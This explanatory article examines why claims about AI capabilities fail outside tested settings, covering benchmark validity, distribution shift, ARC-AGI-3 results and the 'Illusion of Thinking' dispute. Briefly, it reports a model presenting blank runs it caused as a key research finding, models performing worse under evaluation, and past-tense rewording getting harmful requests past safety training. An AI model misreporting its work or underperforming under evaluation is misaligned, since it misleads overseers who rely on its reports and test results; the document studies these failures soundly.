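# Why AI capability claims fail outside the settings where they were tested

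## What a capability claim says and how it can fail

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can or cannot do a kind of task, including examples it was not tested on. "This model can program" and "AI can't do original mathematics" are capability claims, while "This model solved 90 of these 100 problems" only reports a test result. Companies make capability claims when they release products, governments rely on them when they write rules, and researchers include them in paper abstracts. Many of these claims fail because the system does much worse, or much better, when the task, setting, users or date changes. Researchers have four main explanations for this, which differ on where the mistake occurs between the test and the claim.

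By late 2026 the record of AI was impressive but very uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most prominent open question in mathematics, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October the company OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, and Quanta Magazine reported in *Transformation* that almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model.

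In the same autumn, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave leading models the everyday work of their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. The best two met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every finished task. One of the two, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models under study. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because AI had become good enough at it.

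### How a language model is trained and tested

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, for instance in predicting the next word. In post-training, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using human judgements or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer. Nobody writes down the rule the model should use to solve a problem, so developers find out what it can do by testing it.

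The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks (or items) with a scoring rule. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. The grader may be a program that compares answers or runs code, or another language model with a marking scheme. The model often runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance, such as rewording the prompt, allowing more thinking time or taking several attempts.

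A score depends on the prompt, scaffold, budget and grader as well as the model, though headlines usually attribute it to the model alone. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, warns that without effective elicitation testers risk "significantly misestimating what a model can do". They may underestimate a model because the default settings hide an ability, or misjudge it because they fit their prompts too closely to the test items.

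### From ninety passes to a programmer's work

In an invented example, a company gives its new model 100 coding tasks, each requiring a short program that passes hidden checks. The model passes 90, and the company announces that it can do a programmer's work. Getting from that score to that claim takes four steps, each adding something that the previous one did not contain.

The first claim is about the answers. The evidence is 100 programs and the grader's verdict on each, and the only assumption is that the grader works, meaning that a program that passes the checks does what the task asked for.

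Counting the verdicts gives a score of 90%. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two readings of such a score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on these 100 tasks, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar tasks from which these 100 are a sample. As a measure of generalized accuracy, the score has sampling error. If the tasks are independent draws, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.03, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 84% to 96%. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark without being clearly better on tasks of that kind.

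*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that are together sufficient for the wider reading: the test items are independent of the model (so developers did not train on them), they are random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. If the company took its tasks from a popular website of programming exercises, the first condition may not hold.

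The next part of the claim is the ability, "the model can program". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can only infer. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion. It supports the claim that a model will serve as a calculator, but gives little support to the claim that the model is intelligent, because intelligence is a construct. Programming ability is also a construct, so the step from 90% to "can program" needs evidence that the tasks draw on that ability and cover enough of it, which psychologists call construct validity.

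*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows why the score cannot supply that evidence by itself. It uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalisations. In the invented case, the 90 passes fit "can program", but they also fit "can write short programs from complete instructions" and "can write the sort of short program that is common in online exercises". These descriptions predict different results for Monday's work but the same results for every task on the test, so another thousand tasks of the same kind would not show which one is right.

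The last step is the prediction that the model will do a programmer's work at some firm. That work includes tasks the test did not cover: clarifying vague requests, finding the right files among thousands, changing them without breaking anything else, and being available when something breaks months later. The test also measured only the model's answers, whereas the firm will use a product built on the model, have people review the output, and care about the results after that review.

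It is tempting to bridge this with a second study. Suppose the firm knows from its records that its reviewers catch 19 of every 20 faults in code by junior staff. The model fails one task in ten, the reviewers miss one fault in twenty, so one job in 200 will go out faulty. Both inputs may be perfectly sound and the answer still worthless, because the one-in-ten came from short exercises and the one-in-twenty from human mistakes, which may be easier to spot. Reynolds states the general principle as a formula, in which C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and Warr means that the evidence warrants them:

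Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

A capability claim can be poorly supported even when there is good evidence for each step in the argument for it. Vendors of legal research software, for example, advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because of how they had built them, but researchers who later measured the rate found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

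### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the problem at this last step the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. More than 100 experts guided their review, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so it is about as close to an official view as the field has.

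Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach right answers by shortcuts. Even a decent benchmark can miss problems that appear in use. When researchers tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot think of everything. Just rewording a harmful request in the past tense could get it around a model's safety training.

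One cited study comes close to the invented case. An AI agent wrote working code that would have received full marks from a grader that only ran it, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

Bengio and colleagues think that tests overstate the practical usefulness of AI systems more often than they understate it. But they also report experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and they warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected for that reason.

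### Directions in which people extend a claim

To extend a claim is to change something about the test and assume that the result stays put. It matters what changes.

The smallest change is to the wording. Bengio and colleagues note that adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems can significantly reduce models' accuracy. A larger change is to the task, such as from writing a program to repairing someone else's, or from one subject to another. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Tasks can also be longer than the ones tested. A model that succeeds at ten-minute tasks may not succeed at a day-long one, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

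Capability claims can also fail because a test usually involves a model alone, while most work involves a person who decides what to ask and whether to believe the answer. The model's accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how well the two will do together. People also apply a result from the tested model to its successor, or to "AI" in general, and keep repeating it after it has stopped being true. A change of model and the passage of time are separate problems, because the same model can receive new requests and run with new software a year later.

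Some capability claims hold up in new settings better than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark on which models classify photographs. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking hardly changed. Claims like "model A beats model B" generally held on the new pictures, while claims like "model A is right nine times in ten" did not. A ranking may be enough for a buyer who only has to choose between two models, but a buyer who wants to dismiss the programmers needs to know how often the model will be right.

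### Claims that AI cannot do something

Inferring from a bad score that a system lacks an ability involves the same steps as inferring from a good score that it has one, and is no safer. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. On 17 June 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media) reported a top score of 4.17% in *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). It also reported that a research head at Scale AI did not expect abilities to rise quickly.

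Less than four weeks later the figure was 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the new leader, Claude Fable 5, ran in a better scaffold, in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. It also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. US export controls interrupted testing after only 218 of the projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. The June figure was a sound measurement of the systems then available, but the forecast that came with it failed. "AI can now do freelance work" would be a poor replacement, because more than four-fifths of the projects remained undone and we can't tell from the July figure how much of the rise came from the model, the scaffold or the larger budget.

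In February 2026, an official review by Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, including mathematics problems "that require novel insight". This was a fair summary of evidence from before December 2025, but the claim about mathematics was out of date before the end of 2026.

A failed attempt shows that one system, with one prompt and one budget, did not succeed. To claim that a system cannot do the task, someone has to rule out other explanations for the failure. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is difficult to do with high confidence, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and prompts. The same problem arose in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest sociologists held in 2017 to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means no better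 than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best of 160 entries reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off. These outcomes may be unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that low scores support that conclusion only if the entries were diverse enough, the data were large enough, and the surveys asked about the things that matter.

### Four accounts of why claims fail

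On the generalisation account, a capability claim fails because the model learned a rule narrower than the task. The rule works on the test and on similar problems but not beyond them, so the test result doesn't support a prediction about new settings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) takes a moderate version of this position, arguing that recent benchmark gains are real but partly reflect shallow generalisation.

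On the measurement account, a capability claim fails because the test is flawed. Answers leak into the training data, graders pass bad work, or the tasks leave out most of the ability in question. The error then comes earlier, in inferring the ability from the score, and the model may have learned something quite general that nobody has yet measured.

The concept account attributes these failures to ambiguous wording. "Can" may mean once in a hundred tries or every time, and "reasoning" is at least as ambiguous. The inference fails when someone describes the ability, because the evidence supports one meaning of the words and the audience understands another.

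The methods account attributes these failures to how researchers work. They study frontier models (the most capable at a given date) quickly, use procedures they devised themselves, and rarely repeat one another's experiments. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". On this view, the weakness starts with the score and carries into every later step, and it is most visible when a claim is extended to newer models and later dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026) illustrates how small compromises in testing could lead to the claim that "AI can't do X". If nine features of a test each deliver 95% of what the best arrangement would, and the losses are independent and multiply, the test captures 63% of the capability, or 39% if each feature delivers 90%.

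A claim can fail in several of these ways at once. Suppose the firm takes on the invented model and half of its work is sent back. Perhaps twenty of the test tasks closely resembled exercises from its training, and the model had learned to recognise the type. The grader may also have ignored documentation, the manager may have understood "a programmer's work" to include talking to clients, and the company may have run the test only once, on a version that it has since replaced. New tasks would show whether the model had depended on familiar exercises, and a stricter grader would catch the missing documentation, but neither would clarify what the manager meant by "a programmer's work".

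## Learned rules that hold only on familiar problems

Training rewards any rule that gives good answers to the training examples, whether or not it also works on unfamiliar problems. The core of the generalisation account is that a test made of problems similar to those examples can't show which kind of rule a model has learned.

Suppose a firm receives equal numbers of complaints and enquiries by email and wants software to sort them. The software could learn to look for signs of dissatisfaction in the wording, which gives the right label 95% of the time. Or it could instead learn to look for an order number, which is equally accurate because people who complain usually quote one and people who enquire usually don't. Then the firm changes its web form to add the customer's last order number to every message. The order-number rule now labels every email a complaint and is right half the time,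 while the dissatisfaction rule works as well as before.

The order-number rule is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test for reasons unrelated to the intended skill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows in a field but miss cows on a beach. The new web form causes a distribution shift, a difference between the problems a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on later. Before the change, two rules fitted the firm's data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed that this happens in practice. The researchers trained image, language and medical models several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models had nearly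 the same test scores but behaved differently under changed conditions.

### How much worse a rule can get

Ben-David and colleagues worked out a limit on the damage in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For a rule h that sorts things into two classes, they proved that

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_old(h) is the rule's error on the test distribution, which in the example is the share of old-form emails it would label wrongly, and ε_new(h) is its error on the new distribution. The term ½d measures how far apart the two distributions are. For any two rules the software could have learned, the rate at which they disagree on the old emails may differ from the rate on the new ones, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of old and new error that any single rule can reach.

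To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error on the old and new emails, and let λ be that combined error. On the new emails, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the new emails than on the old ones, and on the old emails they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the error of h on the new emails is at most its error on the old ones, plus ½d, plus λ.

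If the two email rules in the example are the only ones available and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 9.5% of the old emails (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 50% of the new ones, so ½d is 0.405. The dissatisfaction rule has the lowest joint error, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The bound on error for the new emails is therefore 0.05 + 0.405 + 0.10, or 55.5%, for both rules, although the order-number rule's real error is 50% and the dissatisfaction rule's is 5%.

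The bound is only an upper limit on the new error. It guarantees that a rule with a low old error will do well in a new setting that is close to the old one, provided some rule does well in both. It does not imply that a rule will do badly when the settings are far apart. It is also hard to use. The firm can estimate the distance from unlabelled new emails, but to know λ it needs the correct labels for them, and with those it could measure the new error directly. A large language model could have learned an enormous variety of rules, and some pair of them will probably disagree widely after almost any change in setting. That can push the bound to 100% or more, where it no longer rules out any error rate.

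Experiments have found regularities in how neural networks behave, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that these typically hold "only within closely related settings". To find out whether a model's learned rule carries over to different problems, researchers have to test the model on them.

### New wording and new structure

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early and much-cited study by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the variants, though the best lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. When a problem about a boy picking kiwis included the remark that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.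 That was a fair reading of the models of 2024, but it is poor evidence about models released two years later.

*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper by Paul, reports a much larger test of rewording, with 264,761 paraphrased questions. The ranking of models released at about the same time hardly changed. The statistic τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.9, meaning that at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. But two models that both scored 100% on the original questions differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to paraphrase.

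Paul's theory is that a ranking survives when the structure of the problems stays the same, while scores collapse when the structure changes. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, had already distinguished comparing methods from measuring what a model can do. For the collapse, Paul's main exhibit is a pair of puzzle benchmarks, on which scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. (On a coding benchmark and its successor the fall was much smaller, from 93.9% to 77.8%, and the ranking held.)

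A fall from 84.6% to 0.37% looks like the order-number rule all over again, only worse. But part of it has other causes.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test whether AI could learn a new skill from very little data. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player gets no instructions and must discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

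With the change from puzzles to games, the solver had to explore, choose its own goal and plan a long series of moves. The scoring also changed, from marking each puzzle right or wrong to awarding roughly (h/a)² for each completed level of a game, where h is the number of actions a capable human player needed and a is the number the AI took. An AI that finished every level of every game, but took four times as many actions as the human, would score 6.25%. A model can therefore be much better at the games than someone used to the older puzzles would assume from its score.

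The starting figure of 84.6% was also suspect. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, on purpose or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that solving the test took little new reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used ARC's numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. If the foundation is right, the figure overstated how well models handled unfamiliar puzzles, and some of the drop corrected that overstatement. The drop on the successor test therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar problems, harder problems, stricter scoring and a possibly inflated starting score.

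The way models lost the games is better evidence of shortcuts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that passed the first level of a game with a missing or distorted idea of how it worked, treated the win as confirmation, and based the wrong strategy for the second level on that win. Human-written scaffolds (ARC Prize calls them harnesses) had a similar problem. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with a scaffold in a variant of one game, but scored 0.0% with or without it in another game.

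A conclusion from the launch scores that AI couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would have held for only about five months. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

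The scaffold accounts for a good part of the rise. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also comes from a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard scaffold, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, both still far above 0.50%.

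A developer can lower a model's error on a new distribution by teaching it a better rule, or by training it on so many similar problems that the distribution is no longer new. ARC Prize made the second route harder this time by publishing only 25 games, keeping 110 private, and designing the private ones to differ from the public ones. These precautions are a reason to take the 100% score seriously as generalisation to new games, but less of a reason to expect the same success on tasks other than short, turn-based games on a grid, because every developer knew the format by September.

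Systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a freely available model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56% without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together, so we can't tell from the score how the underlying model would do on a problem nobody had designed for.

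The ARC Prize table also contains what looks like a case of underspecification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A buyer who saw only those two tests would have thought the models nearly equal, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Rankings can also reverse between tests. xAI's Grok 4.7 is 20 points behind Inkling on ARC-AGI-2 but scores four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. The table doesn't list the scaffold used for each run, so differences in set-up may explain some of these results.

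### The same rule on a larger grid

To separate an unfamiliar problem from a harder one, researchers need to change one thing and hold the rest still. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, came close to this in October. They used programs that each generate endless versions of one ARC-style puzzle, with the same hidden rule but new colours, positions and grid sizes. They then trained three small language models on 50 versions of each of 123 puzzles. One copy of each model saw only small grids (up to 15 by 15) and another saw only large ones (over 16 by 16). The researchers tested both copies on new puzzles of both sizes, with these results:

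| Model | Trained small, tested small | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

Qwen3's score fell by 44 points when the grids grew, though the rules were the same. The third column shows how much of that fall came from large grids being harder. The copy of Qwen3 trained on large grids got 65% of them right, so size itself accounts for only about 3.5 points, and the other 41 came from training on the wrong size. T5Gemma's fall splits more evenly, with about 30 points from difficulty and 28 from the mismatch between training and test sizes. The 84-point fall between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 can't be divided this way because that comparison has no equivalent of the third column.

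The drop also depended on the direction of the shift. Qwen3 lost only 14 points going from large grids to small ones, and T5Gemma did better on the small grids, which it had never trained on. A distribution shift can therefore raise a score when the new problems are easier.

When Nishat and colleagues gave their models the original ARC-AGI puzzles, Qwen3's score dropped from 54.4% to 3.5%, and 3.5% was its best result across several stages of training. This drop is more dramatic than the one for grid size but less informative, because these puzzles were both new and harder. More varied training helped somewhat. Training on 193 kinds of puzzle instead of 60 raised Qwen3's score on a fixed set of 50 kinds from 39.3% to 51.6%, although the gain came from only some of them.

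These models are very small, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. A larger grid is also a longer string of text, so the added length may explain some of the failure on larger grids. We therefore can't infer from this study how often frontier models learn narrow rules. It does show that a model can get two-thirds of new test items right and still have learned a rule that fails when the grid size changes.

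### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The question of problem size had already caused a public dispute in June 2025, over the leading models of the time. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five take 31 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, the solver ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom.

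The researchers found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Two further findings suggested that the length of the answers did not fully explain this collapse. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the reasoning models began to write out less of their working, though they were well within their output limit. And when the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

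Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author, appeared in reply within days and made three objections. First, the Tower of Hanoi test required models to print every move, and some stopped because the answer was getting too long, sometimes stating this as the reason. Second, the grader marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Third, when asked for a short program that would print the moves, models gave correct answers for 15 disks, well past the supposed point of collapse.

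The impossible puzzles were a plain error in the test. But Lawsen later said he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained its own mistakes, and the argument about output limits explains less than its supporters thought. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. A bare list of moves would exceed that limit at about 13 disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, near-perfect at five, had already failed at ten. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

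Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the obstacle, and models still had trouble at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The original paper's Tower of Hanoi result therefore reflected a real weakness in the models, but its River Crossing result was largely due to a faulty test.

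It is still unclear what this weakness is. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time, so a steep fall need not mean that the model lacks the rule. Models also fail when the prompt gives them the method, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out a procedure rather than finding one. The program for 15 disks is only weak evidence that a model knows the rule, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise and the training data must contain many copies of the solution. Nishat and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a cleaner setting. Their Qwen1.5 model solved 33.7% of puzzles when it had to draw the answer grid and 59.0% when it wrote a program to produce it, so a test that allowed only drawings would have missed much of what the model could do.

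### Whether general ability is out of reach in principle

A few critics go much further than Apple's researchers did. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, no matter how large the model is or how much data it has. If they are right, failures to generalise are permanent, and we can know without testing that every broad claim of ability is false.

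Landgrebe and Smith argue that a low error in training predicts a low error later only if the later problems come from the same distribution. Human beings and their surroundings, they say, are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution. Such systems are called non-ergodic, which means that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, and almost everyone ends up close to broke, so the average over many players would mislead an individual. Landgrebe and Smith hold that all data about human behaviour have this kind of defect, and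 that no training set can therefore be adequate.

The usual reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They answer that nobody could ever obtain the equations or measure the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good answer to proposals to simulate a brain particle by particle, but developers of language models don't propose that. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a further argument that copying the whole system is the only way to get the ability.

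The bigger gap is in the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible". When the distribution changes, the theory no longer guarantees that a rule will work, but the rule still might. The dissatisfaction rule had no useful guarantee either, and it worked well with the new form. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. So some physical systems do cope with a changing world, and the mathematics of training error alone can't show that no artificial one will.

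They acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove their case, since a broken test shows only that the test is broken. But they predict that machines will fail on new tests that developers cannot train for, because they believe a model can't handle strings of text that were missing from its training data. They say this is already obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking*, but don't mention the replies to it.

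As it stands, that prediction has failed. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one until Alpöge and Claude found it in November. The same is true of the cycle double cover conjecture and of OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. These proofs were long, correct sequences of new text. If "familiar" is defined strictly enough to support a claim of impossibility, a model that could only recombine familiar solutions to familiar problems would not have found them.

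Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is the wrong place to look, because its rules don't change between training and use, a program can check each step, and terms such as "prime number" don't change meaning during a conversation. This is reasonable, and less extreme critics make a similar point. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in April that reasoning models can automate work where they have good knowledge of the field and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions. The foundation added that efficient adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation was still "well outside our reach". According to Faisal, it is now building ARC-AGI-4 to test for invention and plans to launch it in early 2027.

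But this reply narrows the claim from what any machine could ever do with unfamiliar material to what machines can do with it in fields without fixed rules or quick feedback. The theorems don't refute that narrower claim, and experiments can test it.

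## Average scores, uneven ability and long tasks

A change in the mix of tasks can make a capability claim fail, even when the model does as well on each kind of task as it did in the test.

Suppose a model gets 95% of familiar tasks right and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are its accuracy on the two kinds of task, and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of each kind, which add up to 1. If 90% of the test tasks are familiar, the model scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 88.5%. A firm whose work is only 40% familiar will see 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30, or 56%. The order-number rule in the email example went wrong on enquiries that it would once have labelled correctly, whereas this model has got worse at nothing. The drop equals the change in the familiar share times the difference between the two accuracies (0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325), so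 a model that was equally good at both kinds would have lost nothing.

A different mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. A second model might get 85% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones right. It would score 82.5% on the test, six points behind the first model, but 70% at the firm, 14 points ahead. Researchers who rebuilt ImageNet found that rankings held up, but they followed the original procedure, which probably kept the mix much the same.

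Claims that a model can't do a task can fail for the same reason. A designer who wants a benchmark to stay difficult may remove the tasks that current models can already do. If unfamiliar tasks then make up 90% of the test, the first model scores 36.5%, although it would score 56% at the firm.

Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of task, so that users can supply their own weights, is only a partial remedy. If 90 of a test's 100 tasks are familiar, only ten are unfamiliar, and a score of three out of ten has a standard error of about 14 points. The firm would forecast 56%, but the model's accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%, because the test gives the least precise estimate for the tasks that matter most to the firm. The remedy also requires sorting the tasks beforehand, and users often can't tell which ones will be unfamiliar to a model.

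### Why users meet the large gaps

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), the economist Gans models what happens when users can't see where an AI is reliable. Gans takes the word "jagged" from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it for systems that do well at one task and badly at another that looks much like it.

Gans places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, so two answers tend to differ more the further apart their tasks are. The AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers, which gives the best possible guess. If the gap between the points has length X and the task is at distance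 d from one end, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This error is zero at either end, largest in the middle, and X/6 on average over the gap.

Users often land in the large gaps for the same reason that people crossing a bridge can spend most of the walk on its long spans. If the bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk is on the 8-metre spans. The average span a walker is on is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

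With randomly scattered points, the average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The user's expected squared error is therefore (2/λ)/6, or 1/(3λ). A benchmark that weights every gap equally gives 1/(6λ), half the user's expected error. In general, the user's expected error is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's figure, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the ratio is 1.36. With evenly spaced points, CV is zero and the two figures are equal.

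This mistake can lead people to adopt tools that leave them worse off. Gans gives each user a tolerance for error, q, and makes the tool worth having only if the expected squared error is no more than q. Anyone whose q lies between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ) will adopt the tool because of its benchmark score and be worse off. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap and so halves the error, but users still face twice the error the benchmark implies, so failures may keep surprising them even as benchmark scores improve. A user who could see the gaps would do better by relying on the AI only near the known points, and would gain something from even a poor model.

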